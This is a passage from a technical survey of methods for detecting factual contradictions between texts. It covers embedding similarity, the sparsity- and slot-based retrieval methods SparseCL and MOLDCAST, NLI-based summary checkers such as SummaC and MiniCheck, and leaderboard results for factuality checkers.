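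Adeola's collection, FOF-Bench, has 83,263 triplets built from Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, short stories and logic exercises. A language model wrote both the rewrites and the altered copies. One anchor describes calculations about a magnesium surface. The altered copy changes "magnesium" to "beryllium", while the rewrite keeps "magnesium" but is wordier. Other altered copies change a number, swap cause and effect, or reverse the order of events. Adeola trained FOF-80M, an embedding model with 80 million parameters, on 66,610 of the triplets and tested it on 8,327 others.

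| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine of anchor and rewrite | 0.827 | 0.982 |
| Average cosine of anchor and altered copy | 0.992 | 0.950 |
| Triplets in which the rewrite is closer | 0.42% | 29.37% |
| AUROC | 0.007 | 0.400 |

Before training, the altered copy was closer to the anchor in 99.58% of the triplets. Training moved the gap between the two cosines in the right direction in 98.5% of the triplets, but the altered copy was still closer in about 71%.

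The averages look better than this because the gaps were large in the triplets where the rewrite scored higher. The average gap after training is 0.033 in the rewrite's favour. If only 29% of triplets have a gap in that direction, those gaps must average at least 0.11. So FOF-80M seems to separate a minority of alterations clearly and miss most of the others. Most of the change in scores also came from greater tolerance of rewording, since the rewrites' cosine rose by 0.155 while that of the altered copies fell by only 0.042.

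The starting figure of 99.58% is weaker evidence against the original model than it seems, because the rewrites are about five times as long as the anchors (574 words on average, against 116). FOF-Bench otherwise makes the same comparison that gave Frias AUROCs of zero, between closely worded contradictions and distantly worded restatements. With the original model, the altered copy's average lead was 0.119 for the least expanded quarter of the rewrites and 0.217 for the most expanded quarter. After training, the correlation with length nearly disappeared. But FOF-Bench has no long rewrites that contain an altered fact, so it can't show whether FOF-80M would detect one.

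### What the retrained model loses

The original model looks much better on ordinary sentence pairs. For pairs from SNLI, the collection of photo captions, its average cosine falls from 0.52 for entailment to 0.43 for neutral and 0.30 for contradiction. It probably does better here because crowd workers wrote SNLI's false captions from scratch, often describing a different scene, whereas an altered copy keeps almost every word. A developer who checked an encoder only on SNLI could easily conclude that cosine similarity detects contradictions.

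After training, the three averages were 0.89, 0.86 and 0.80, so the gap between entailment and contradiction shrank from 0.22 to 0.08. Adeola also trained simple classifiers to predict the SNLI label from the two embeddings. The better classifier was 71% accurate with the original model's embeddings and 53% accurate with FOF-80M's.

Adeola attributes much of this to omission. An entailed caption usually leaves out some of the premise's content, but every rewrite in the training data kept all the anchor's facts, so FOF-80M learned to give a lower score when a fact is missing. Omission can't be the whole explanation, since many texts that disagree or have little in common now also score high.

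The problem is clearer with summaries, which have to leave things out. On SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries with expert ratings, the correlation between cosine similarity and the experts' rating of factual consistency fell from 0.21 with the original model to 0.02 with FOF-80M. One summary, about a footballer whom Chelsea wanted to sign, got full marks for consistency from the experts and 0.91 from the original model, but only 0.45 from FOF-80M. Another summary combined the right Liverpool players with false claims about drug use, and FOF-80M scored it 0.89, compared with 0.41 from the original model. Adeola chose these examples because the two models disagreed, and in others FOF-80M did better. For instance, it correctly gave a lower score than the original model to a summary that misreported which club a player wanted to play for.

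Adeola describes the model as a "soft factual fingerprint", not a general measure of factuality. It might help check whether a complete rewrite kept everything, but it is weak even for that, since it still ranks the altered copy first in 71% of tests. Nobody checked the generated texts by hand, so some of the rewrites may contain errors.

### SparseCL and concentrated differences

Retraining also doesn't solve the geometric problem that cosine similarity can't be high for every contradiction and low for every agreement. *SparseCL* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by looking at the shape of the difference between two embeddings. The method is designed for contradiction retrieval, which means searching a large collection for passages that contradict a query.

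Suppose each dimension of an embedding stood for one identifiable piece of meaning. Changing a fact would then alter a few dimensions a lot, while rewording a text might alter many dimensions slightly. Real embeddings aren't organized this way, so Xu and colleagues train a second encoder to make it so. They measure how concentrated a difference is with the Hoyer sparsity. For two embeddings h₁ and h₂ with d dimensions, it is

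Hoyer(h₁, h₂) = (√d − ‖h₁ − h₂‖₁ / ‖h₁ − h₂‖₂) / (√d − 1)

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of x's entries, and ‖x‖₂ is its ordinary length. The result is 1 when the whole difference lies in one dimension and 0 when it is spread evenly over all of them.

In a four-dimensional example, a contradiction differs from the report by (1, 0, 0, 0), and a paraphrase differs from it by (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The first difference has a sparsity of 1, and the second has (2 − 0.4/0.2)/(2 − 1) = 0. The contradiction differs from the paraphrase by (0.9, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1), which has a sparsity of 0.69. The contradiction scores high against both the report and the paraphrase, while those two, which agree, score 0 against each other. Cosine similarity could not produce this pattern.

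In training, the usual roles are reversed. The contradiction is the text that should score high with the anchor, and the paraphrase is the one that should score low. Hoyer sparsity ignores the size of a difference, so it can't tell whether two texts are even about the same thing. The final score therefore adds an ordinary cosine:

score = cosine + α · Hoyer

Xu and colleagues choose the weight α on separate validation data.

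GPT-4 wrote paraphrases and contradictions of passages from two question-answering collections, MSMARCO and HotpotQA. On the HotpotQA passages, an ordinary encoder gave contradictions and paraphrases the same median sparsity, 0.211. After training, the medians were 0.632 for contradictions and 0.281 for paraphrases. NDCG@10 measures search quality and is 1 when the right passages fill the top of the first ten results. On HotpotQA, cosine similarity scored 0.595 and SparseCL scored 0.967. On ArguAna, a set of real debate arguments and counter-arguments, the score rose only from 0.658 to 0.704.

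GPT-4's contradictions were often much cruder than a changed number. One described ice hockey as a non-contact sport played on grass by kicking a soft leather ball. The separation was far smaller on human-written pairs. In the version published in 2025, *Contradiction Retrieval via Contrastive Learning with Sparsity*, Xu and colleagues retrained the encoder on SNLI and found an average sparsity of 0.376 for contradictions and 0.347 for entailments. On MNLI, the averages were 0.422 and 0.364.

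### MOLDCAST and clashing values

In *MOLDCAST*, Banerjee and Usbeck (December 2026) compare texts slot by slot. An encoder describes each text by a fixed number of slots. In each slot c, the text has a commitment a_c between 0 and 1, which represents how far it fills the slot, and a value v_c, a short list of numbers representing what it fills it with. The clash between a query q and a stored text d, over n slots, is

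K(q, d) = (1/n) Σ_c a_c(q) · a_c(d) · ‖v_c(q) − v_c(d)‖²

A slot adds to the clash only if both texts commit to it and their values differ. In a two-slot example, slot 1 holds the cut in deaths, slot 2 holds the length of the trial, and each value is a single number. The drug-trial report has a commitment of 0.9 and a value of 1 in slot 1. It doesn't give the trial's length, so in slot 2 it has a commitment of 0.1 and a value of 0.

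| Text compared with the report | Slot 1: commitment, value | Slot 2: commitment, value | Clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.9, 1 | 0.1, 0 | 0 |
| Changed number (21%) | 0.9, 3 | 0.1, 0 | ½ × 0.9 × 0.9 × 2² = 1.62 |
| Added claim (two years) | 0.9, 1 | 0.9, 2 | ½ × 0.9 × 0.1 × 2² = 0.18 |

This would help an evaluator separate a contradiction from a fact that only one text mentions, but the trained models don't work this way. Banerjee and Usbeck found that every slot commits on every passage, and that the slots behave as copies of one another instead of specializing. If the report's commitment in slot 2 were 0.9, the added claim would produce a clash of 1.62, the same as the contradiction's.

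The clash avoids the geometric problem because a high clash means that two values are far apart, and two texts can both be far from a third while holding the same value. Like SparseCL's sparsity, it has to be used alongside cosine similarity. When Banerjee and Usbeck ranked a whole collection by the clash alone, unrelated passages came first, so a high clash is evidence of contradiction only if the two texts are already known to share a subject.

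The formula also lets a standard search index calculate the full score, cosine plus α times the clash, for every text in a collection, whereas SparseCL has to find 1,000 candidates by cosine first and then rerank them. This works because the squared distance expands to ‖v(q)‖² + ‖v(d)‖² − 2 v(q)·v(d), and every term is a product of something computed from the query and something computed from the stored text.

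### Solving the benchmarks without the query

On SparseCL's three benchmarks, the two methods performed equally well on average. Banerjee and Usbeck then looked at the passages with the most extreme values in individual slots and found one slot that separated GPT-4's contradictions from genuine descriptions. The contradictions tended to have placeholder names, such as John Doe, and deflating claims, such as a record never reaching the charts. On HotpotQA, the best single slot separated contradictions from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.99, without a query for comparison.

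To measure how much this helped, they ran a query-free control that replaced the learned representation of every query with the average over all the test queries. The cosine still compared each query with each passage, but the sparsity or clash depended on the passage alone. If the methods worked by comparing facts, their advantage over plain cosine should have disappeared. MOLDCAST kept 79 to 95% of that advantage, while SparseCL kept 79% on ArguAna, 63% on HotpotQA and 28% on MSMARCO.

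Much of the success on these benchmarks therefore came from recognizing what machine-written contradictions look like. FOF-Bench allows a similar but simpler shortcut, since always choosing the longer text would get nearly every triplet right. FOF-80M evidently did not learn this shortcut, because it scored only 29%.

Banerjee and Usbeck built a new benchmark that a method cannot solve by ignoring the query. They started from VitaminC, a dataset of real Wikipedia revisions in which an edit changes whether a sentence supports or refutes some claim. The sentence before the edit, a, and the sentence after it, b, both go into the collection. They paraphrased each sentence by machine-translating it into German and back, and used the paraphrases, a′ and b′, as queries. For a′, the right answer is b, which contradicts it, and the distractor is a. For b′, the right answer is a and the distractor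 is b. A preference for b regardless of the query helps with a′ and hurts equally with b′, so a method that ignores the query can get at most one of the two right.

The test set has 3,932 queries. A number changes in 61% of them, a name in 21%, other wording in 17%, and a negation in 1%. Pairwise accuracy is the share of queries where the contradiction scores above the distractor.

| Method | Pairwise accuracy | Without the query |
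|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1.2% | – |
| SparseCL | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| MOLDCAST (16 slots of 8 numbers) | 39.9% | 12.5% |

MOLDCAST is clearly the better of the two trained methods, and most of its gain now depends on the query. It still scores below the 50% expected by chance.

Cosine similarity scored only 1.2% because the task is to put the contradiction first, and plain cosine placed the agreeing sentence closer in 98.8% of cases. It therefore almost always identified which of the two sentences agreed with the query. On FOF-Bench, an ordinary encoder placed the contradiction closer in 99.58% of cases. The encoders are different, but wording explains the contrast better. In FOF-Bench only the contradiction shares the anchor's wording, whereas the two Wikipedia sentences are almost identical, so rewording the query takes it about equally far from both. Banerjee and Usbeck also kept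 only the paraphrases that preserved every number and capitalized word, so the agreeing sentence matched the query exactly on those details. An evaluator with one summary and one source can't use cosine this way, because there is no second, nearly identical candidate to compare.

SparseCL's sparsity score did not separate contradictions from distractors on the new benchmark, with a median of 0.209 for contradictions and 0.210 for distractors. Banerjee and Usbeck reproduced SparseCL's published result on HotpotQA with their training procedure, so a faulty setup is unlikely to be the cause. They suspect the cause is rewording. The query differs from both sentences in many words, and one changed fact hardly affects how concentrated that difference is. The same would apply to most faithful summaries, which also reword their sources.

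### Fingerprints of numbers

To find out why MOLDCAST did better, Banerjee and Usbeck wrote five sentence templates, such as one about how many games a team won, and filled them with the numbers 1 to 100 in digits and in words. The clash between two sentences depended almost entirely on their numbers. Sentences with the same number but different templates clashed only about 5% as much as sentences with different numbers. This explains why the method still works on paraphrases, since the values change when a number changes but barely respond to the words around it.

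But the values reflect how a number is written rather than its size. The clash between 6 and 7 was as large as that between 6 and 90, and numbers with the same last digit, such as 6 and 16, clashed about a quarter less than other pairs. The training examples probably encourage this, because each one requires only that the sentence with the changed number clash with the query, whether the number changed by 1 or by 1,000.

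As Banerjee and Usbeck point out, a summary that says "about 1,200" where its source has 1,250 therefore clashes with the source as badly as one that says 9,000. The word "about" makes the first summary compatible with the source, but recognizing this requires knowing that 1,250 is near 1,200. Rounding is common in summaries, so an evaluator who used the clash to check them would get many false alarms. Spelled-out numbers would cause more, because "six" and "6" still clashed half as much as two different numbers. The paraphrase of the drug-trial report could cause such a false alarm because it changes "Thirty" to "30".

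Ordinary embeddings don't reliably capture the size of quantities. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 encoders on phrases such as "3 meters". Two widely used encoders placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look alike. On what amounted to a test of which of two quantities was nearer to a third, the encoders averaged 68% accuracy, and the best reached 75%. Opitz and Michail then trained a regression to give more weight to the dimensions that best reflected physical distance, but average accuracy rose by only one or two points.

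### The cost to general retrieval

Developers mostly want embeddings for search, and several studies have measured how training for finer distinctions affects it. In experiments by Ralev and colleagues, this training cut search quality by 8 to 40%, although near-miss sentences made up only 19% of the training examples. Sentences with a negation or a reversed spatial relation moved away from the originals, but sentences with swapped roles did not separate clearly.

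An earlier experiment showed a similar trade-off. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, trained an encoder to place a sentence near a hedged version of itself ("I will probably go to school") and far from a negated one. Its score on NevIR, a test of searching with negated queries where guessing gives 25%, rose from 8% to 41%, but its score on a standard set of search benchmarks fell from 43.1 to 35.8. Its average across all 56 general benchmarks fell by less than two points, partly because it became better at classifying texts by sentiment. Training on more of the hedged and negated examples increased both the gains and the losses.

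In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026), an encoder trained to match terms with their definitions, with near-misses included, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on a negation test. The share of noun-phrase paraphrases it found within the first ten results dropped from 70.4% to 65.6%. But a version trained without near-misses, which also pooled its token vectors differently, dropped to 65.5%, so the loss seems to come from specialized training in general rather than from the near-misses.

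The source of the near-misses also matters. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) reports that a model can learn to recognize that negatives are machine-written, the same kind of shortcut that the query-free control exposed. On one question-answering benchmark, adding these negatives carelessly lowered search quality to 53.2, while a method that suppressed the shortcut raised it from 56.8 to 59.0. The negatives were meant to improve search, not to detect contradictions, but the result suggests that developers can avoid part of the loss in search quality.

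Training for search may weaken a model's grasp of facts. In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) compared embedding models with the language models they were built from. Each model had to pick the true continuation of a passage from four that differed in small details. The language models were typically right 60 to 70% of the time and the embedding models 25 to 35%, where guessing gives 25%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the language models picked the continuation to which they assigned the highest probability, while the embedding models picked the one with the highest cosine similarity. But when Wu and colleagues reworded the true continuations, one embedding model got right only about 30% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so its successes had depended largely on wording.

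The loss arises when one vector has to serve both purposes. SparseCL and MOLDCAST avoid it by leaving the search embedding unchanged and storing a second set of numbers. Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) separated the tasks further in *Negation is Not Semantic*, which describes a system that searches medical papers for evidence about a claim. Filtering embedding results had helped them find contradictions but lost supporting papers. They switched to keyword search with separate procedures for the two kinds of evidence, and used an NLI model to confirm the contradictions. But their filter for contradictions keeps only sentences with an explicit negation, so it would discard a paper that reported 21% when the claim said 12%.

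Ralev and colleagues also recommend two stages. After an ordinary embedding search, a small neural network compares two texts using the cosine between every token in one and every token in the other, including where the matches fall. This method separated near-misses much better than a single cosine, especially when they trained the network and the encoder together. Because the network needs the tokens of both texts, it has to run separately for each pair, so they apply it only to the 100 best candidates from the search.

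## Checking entailment with NLI models

An encoder turns each text into a separate vector, so the comparison can use only the information in those vectors. An NLI model processes both texts together and can compare the "12%" in one directly with the "21%" in the other. This kind of direct comparison probably explains why Deng's language models separated PAWS pairs so much better when they processed both sentences together.

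### How an NLI model labels a pair

Most NLI models consist of a general language model, such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa, with a small classifier on top. The program joins the premise and the hypothesis into one sequence, with a special token at the start and another between the two texts. In each layer of the network, every token's vector changes according to all the other tokens, including those of the other text. By the last layer, the vector for "21%" can reflect the fact that the premise has "12%" in the same place. The classifier turns the start token's vector into three scores, z_E for entailment, z_N for neutral and z_C for contradiction, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For contradiction, the formula is

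P(contradiction) = exp(z_C) / [exp(z_E) + exp(z_N) + exp(z_C)]

If the model scored the drug-trial report and the version with the changed number 1 for entailment, 2 for neutral and 5 for contradiction, the probabilities would be 0.017, 0.047 and 0.936. Training adjusts the model's parameters on pairs from SNLI, MNLI or similar datasets so that the labels annotators chose get higher probabilities.

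An NLI model gives contradictory texts and unrelated texts different labels, and swapping the two texts can change the result. The geometric limits on cosine similarity don't apply, because the model doesn't assign each text a fixed position.

The drawback of NLI models is that they need much more computation than cosine similarity. Comparing 1,000 summaries with one another by cosine requires 1,000 encoder runs and some quick arithmetic, while an NLI model has to run 999,000 times, once for every ordered pair.

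### Testing for paraphrase in both directions

An evaluator can test whether two texts entail each other by running the model twice, first with the source as the premise and then with the variant. The two labels together also distinguish most of the other cases.

| Source as premise | Variant as premise | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | entailment | Same facts: a paraphrase or an emphasis change |
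| entailment | neutral | The variant omits something |
| neutral | entailment | The variant adds something |
| neutral | neutral | Each text has something the other lacks, or they are unrelated |
| contradiction | contradiction | The texts conflict |

For a single score, the evaluator can take the lower of the two entailment probabilities. If the model gives the paraphrase of the trial report 0.97 in one direction and 0.94 in the other, the paraphrase scores 0.94. The version without the side effects might get 0.98 and 0.03, so it scores 0.03, even though everything in it is true. Researchers also use this two-way test to group a language model's sampled answers by meaning.

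Whether two texts contradict each other should not depend on their order, but a model's label sometimes does. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), language models labelled pairs of mathematical sentences in both orders, and about one in ten contradiction labels changed when the order was reversed. An evaluator who gets "contradiction" in only one order has reason to check the pair by hand.

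Some sentence structures mislead NLI models whichever of the two texts comes first. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) describes a model that treated accusations and other reported speech as established fact. The model also gave a high entailment score to the claim that an event had happened when the premise stated only that somebody anticipated it. It made the opposite kind of error on a sentence saying that Jesse helped Skylar even though Jesse had homework to do, finding a contradiction between the helping and the homework. Such sentences are common in research reports, which often describe what a sponsor claimed or what a trial found "even though" an earlier one had failed.

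### From sentence pairs to whole documents

NLI datasets mostly pair one sentence with another, but a summary has to follow from a document that may run to dozens of sentences. Early attempts to use NLI models on summaries failed. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) tested whether a BERT model trained on MNLI could tell if news articles supported sentences from machine-written summaries. Its balanced accuracy was 51.5%, barely above guessing. The result may have been worse because they had removed all the neutral examples, where the premise neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis, from its training data.

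Kryściński and colleagues then built their own training data. A program took single sentences from news articles and reworded some by translating them into another language and back. It changed the meaning of others by adding or removing a negation, or by swapping a name, a number or a pronoun. They trained a model called FactCC on about a million of these examples, with the whole article as the premise and only two labels, consistent and inconsistent. FactCC scored 74.2% on the same 503 summary sentences.

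These synthetic errors are near-copies of source sentences, much like the altered copies in FOF-Bench. The replacement names and numbers came from the same article, so FactCC was trained on garbled facts but not on invented ones. *Falsesum* (2022) reviews later tests in which FactCC did well only on easy cases, where summaries that copy their source tend to be accurate and those that reword it tend to be wrong.

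Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, argued that the main problem was the length of the input. In their example, an NLI model that read a whole document and a whole three-sentence summary gave entailment a probability of 0.91, although nothing in the document supported the last sentence. When the same model compared the texts sentence by sentence, it gave these entailment probabilities:

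| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The zero-shot version of SummaC, which needs no further training, keeps the highest value in each column and averages those values. If E_ij is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, and the summary has N sentences, then

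score = (1/N) Σ_j max_i E_ij

Here the score is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04)/3, or 0.67. Only the highest value for each summary sentence counts, and it comes from the source sentence that best supports it, so irrelevant source sentences don't lower the score. On six collections of summaries with human labels, zero-shot SummaC averaged 72.1% balanced accuracy, compared with 61.3% for an MNLI model applied to whole documents.

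A different problem is that averaging sentence scores can hide a contradiction. Suppose nine sentences in a ten-sentence summary have strong support and score 0.95, while the tenth contradicts the source and scores 0.05. The average is (9 × 0.95 + 0.05)/10 = 0.86. An accurate summary would rank lower if heavier rewording reduced each sentence's score to 0.85. One false sentence affects the average less as the summary gets longer, and the same dilution affects embeddings of long texts.

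Using the lowest sentence score would expose the false sentence, but a single mistake by the model could then give an accurate summary a low score. If the model wrongly gives a low score to 5% of accurate sentences, and the mistakes are independent, about 40% of accurate ten-sentence summaries will contain at least one wrongly scored sentence. It is more useful to report the low-scoring sentences so that somebody can check them.

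Laban and colleagues also trained SummaC-Conv, which uses all the scores in a column instead of only the highest, and it reached 74.4%. It still averages over the summary's sentences. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) found that its scores did not rise when people made small edits to correct factual errors in summaries. Averaging could have diluted the effect of the corrections, or the NLI model may have missed the errors.

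### Evidence in more than one sentence

Comparing single sentences fails when a summary combines facts from more than one. "In a trial of 1,200 patients, the drug cut deaths by 12%" is an accurate summary of the first two sentences of the trial report, but neither sentence entails it alone, so the sentence-by-sentence method would give it a low score. Laban and colleagues pointed out this limitation and found that comparing blocks of two source sentences worked about as well as comparing single ones. Blocks help only if the relevant sentences are next to each other.

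Later checkers again used longer passages of the source, with training data better suited to the task. AlignScore, from 2023, is a RoBERTa model trained on 4.7 million examples from a wide range of language tasks. It has its own method for splitting long texts and combining the scores.

In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) used far fewer examples, which they designed to require evidence from several places. The claim that one patient in 40 had serious side effects, for instance, follows only from combining two facts in the trial report, that there were 1,200 patients and that 30 of them had serious side effects. For each fact in a claim, they had GPT-4 write two sentences that support it only in combination, and then a document containing both. GPT-4 also wrote a second version of the document without one of the sentences, so the same claim appears with one document that supports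 it and one that doesn't. In a second method, they removed sentences one at a time from real documents and recorded which claims lost their support.

They combined 14,000 of these examples with 21,000 from ANLI, a collection of NLI pairs that earlier models had got wrong. The best MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy on their new benchmark. The same base model scored 61.4% after training on the whole of ANLI, so the gain came mostly from the 14,000 examples.

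Checking the side-effects claim also requires arithmetic, since 1,200 divided by 30 is 40. An NLI model has to learn such relations from examples. FactCC's training on swapped numbers may help distinguish 12% from 21%, but it doesn't cover rates, totals or rounding.

### Shortcuts in the training data

An NLI model can score well on its own test set without comparing the two texts. Researchers found that a classifier could often predict the label in the older datasets from the hypothesis alone. Crowd workers asked to write a false sentence tend to use the same devices, such as negation, and a model can learn to associate them with contradiction. Such a model would label "The drug did not cause strokes" a contradiction regardless of the source text.

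*Math Natural Language Inference* tested whether models label a pair from the hypothesis alone by replacing every premise in its collection with one irrelevant true statement, "Right adjoints preserve limits". The correct label is then always neutral. Four recent language models gave that label almost every time, so this shortcut is not inevitable. An evaluator can run the same test by pairing each summary with the wrong source.

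At least one popular NLI model probably can't distinguish contradictions from unrelated text. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) reports that bart-large-mnli gives contradiction a probability of about 0.99 for both. This is probably because of how the training datasets were made. If both sentences in every training pair describe the same situation, a model can learn to treat a sentence about something else as a false description of that situation.

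VitaminC, the dataset of Wikipedia revisions that MOLDCAST's benchmark draws on, pairs a claim with two almost identical versions of an evidence sentence, one that supports it and one that refutes it. For example, if the claim is that a drug cut deaths by more than 15%, the supporting version might give the figure as 21% and the refuting version as 12%. A model that looks only at the claim gives the same answer for both versions, so it can get at most one right. Lexical overlap hardly helps either, because both versions share about the same number of words with the claim.

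Laban and colleagues measured the effect of adding VitaminC to the MNLI training data. When the model compared single sentences, zero-shot SummaC's balanced accuracy rose only from 70.3% to 72.1%. When it compared whole documents with whole summaries, balanced accuracy rose from 56.4% to 72.1%. With VitaminC, therefore, splitting the texts into sentences no longer improved the zero-shot method's accuracy. Early NLI models seem to have failed on documents at least as much because of their training data as because of the documents' length.

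Newer checkers still rely partly on surface features. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier to predict human judgments of factuality from features such as word overlap. All six metrics they tested, including AlignScore and MiniCheck, did markedly worse on summaries that the classifier got confidently wrong than on those it got confidently right. Harmless edits also affect some checkers. A change of author alone caused trouble for the NLI model that Frias tested.

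### What the benchmarks show

NLI models had a strong reputation in 2022, largely because of a benchmark called TRUE. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes how TRUE converted 11 existing datasets to a single yes-or-no label and measured each metric's AUROC on individual examples. The best performers, well ahead of BERTScore, were large NLI models and methods that generate questions from one text and answer them from the other. The labels were not fully reliable, because the TRUE researchers found annotation errors in 35 of 80 examples that the three best metrics had all misclassified.

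TRUE's datasets, which range from summaries to dialogue, also predate current language models. For MiniCheck, Tang and colleagues assembled LLM-AggreFact, mostly from the output of recent language models. Each example has a document, a claim and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. A checker's score is its balanced accuracy averaged across the datasets. An 11-billion-parameter NLI model from the TRUE study scored only 61.0%, lower than zero-shot SummaC.

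Newer entries on the leaderboard are much larger models. *HalluGuard* (2025) gives results for Qwen3-32B, a general language model. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a system that asks commercial models from three companies questions about each claim and combines the answers. They compare it with nimble-v4-max, which had the best published average in November 2026. The leaderboard now includes an eleventh dataset, so the averages below cover only the original ten.

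| Checker | Year | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model from the TRUE study | 2022 | 61.0% |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 2021 | 67.9% |
| AlignScore | 2023 | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck | 2024 | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 76.7% |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 78.4% |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 78.7% |

Over all 11 datasets, the last two score 79.45% and 79.51%. Hobbs and Hinson's 95% confidence interval is about two points wide, so the order of the leading systems means little. Hobbs and Hinson are founders of the company that sells GauntletScore, but they have published its answers for every claim, so others can check the score.

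Progress since MiniCheck has been uneven. On claims from Wikipedia articles, balanced accuracy rose from 72% for MiniCheck to 87% for nimble-v4-max. On ExpertQA, which has answers to experts' questions, every leading system still scores about 60%. On AggreFact-CNN, a dataset of news summaries, nimble-v4-max scores 67.6%, slightly below MiniCheck's 69.9%.

The news summaries have several sentences and are usually right except for one detail. One of the commercial models in GauntletScore, working alone and judging each summary as a whole, caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. The full system caught 33 and scored 76.5%. In eight of the 15 cases that only the full system got right, the difference came from reading the summary one sentence at a time. The margin is uncertain with so few unsupported summaries, but a large modern model evidently still tends to miss a single error in a mostly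 accurate text.

Hobbs and Hinson also gave their system a separate rule that compares the numbers in the claim with those in the source. The rule caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones. They don't analyse these errors, but rounded numbers and numbers calculated from others would both produce such false alarms.

### Unsupported or contradicted

The benchmark figures above all measure how well a checker can tell whether a source supports a claim, but not whether it can tell that the source contradicts the claim. The three NLI probabilities add up to 1, so when the entailment probability is low, the rest can be in neutral, contradiction or both. The invented figures below, for three summary sentences with the trial report as the premise, show why an entailment score alone can't distinguish these cases.

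| Summary sentence | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment minus contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowered mortality by 12%. | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| The trial ran for two years. | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| The drug cut deaths by 21%. | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | −0.93 |

A metric that uses only the entailment column gives the last two sentences the same score. This may be acceptable for checking whether a summary is faithful, since neither sentence belongs in the summary, but it is a serious fault for checking whether two texts disagree. Two accurate news reports of one event usually contain different details, so the metric would flag both.

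Most of the well-known checkers merge neutral and contradictory pairs. FactCC has only two labels, and SummaC uses the entailment probability by default. For MiniCheck, Tang and colleagues relabelled ANLI's neutral and contradictory pairs as "unsupported". They did not make contradiction a separate class in LLM-AggreFact because it is rare there. MiniCheck's synthetic examples also turn supported claims into unsupported ones by removing evidence, which produces neutral pairs rather than contradictory ones.

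To test whether the contradiction probability helps, Laban and colleagues retrained SummaC-Conv with different combinations of the three probabilities, using three NLI models. Adding contradiction to entailment changed balanced accuracy from 74.4% to 74.0% with one model, from 69.2% to 70.2% with another and from 72.6% to 73.0% with the third. These results may understate how much information the contradiction probability carries, because the six collections label summaries only as consistent or inconsistent. Inventions and contradictions both count as inconsistent, so a method gains nothing on this data by distinguishing between them.

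Leaving out the contradiction probability avoids false alarms from irrelevant source sentences. When a checker takes the highest entailment probability across 33 source sentences, the 32 irrelevant ones usually score near zero and don't affect the result. If it takes the highest contradiction probability instead, a false alarm on any one of those 32 makes an accurate summary sentence appear to contradict the source. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per source sentence and independent errors, this would happen to 48% of accurate summary sentences. *Trustworthy RAG* uses entailment for this reason, since bart-large-mnli would have penalized every harmless document on another subject. It is probably better to find the source passages about the same fact first, for instance by cosine similarity, and check the contradiction probability only for those.

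Some metrics do use the contradiction probability. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) subtracts it from the entailment probability, as in the last column of the table, so a negative score means contradiction is more likely than entailment. For a single pair of statements, this separates all three cases fairly well. A score near zero is still ambiguous, because the model may have assigned nearly all the probability to neutral or split it evenly between entailment and contradiction.

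Averaging NLI scores brings the ambiguity back, because entailed sentences can offset contradictions. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) gives 5 points for an entailed sentence, 3 for a neutral one and 1 for a contradiction, then averages the scores of 100 sentences from each of four models. Gemini Pro had the highest average, 2.58, with 22 entailed sentences, although it also had the most contradictions, 43. Llama-3 had 25 contradictions and averaged 2.50. The average would therefore mislead anyone looking for the model that contradicts the reference least often, while the count of contradictions would answer that question directly.

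### Two studies of model-written text

Two studies from 2026 applied NLI models to large numbers of generated texts. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) used 11,515 questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. For each question, a language model summarized the human replies to make a reference answer. Four open models then answered each question in fewer than 50 words. The researchers compared each answer with the reference by cosine similarity between averaged RoBERTa token vectors and by NLI with bart-large-mnli.

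| Model | Average cosine | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 99.20% | 9.0% | 85.8% | 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.10% | 3.4% | 89.4% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.47% | 4.1% | 90.4% | 5.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.51% | 8.7% | 87.0% | 4.3% |

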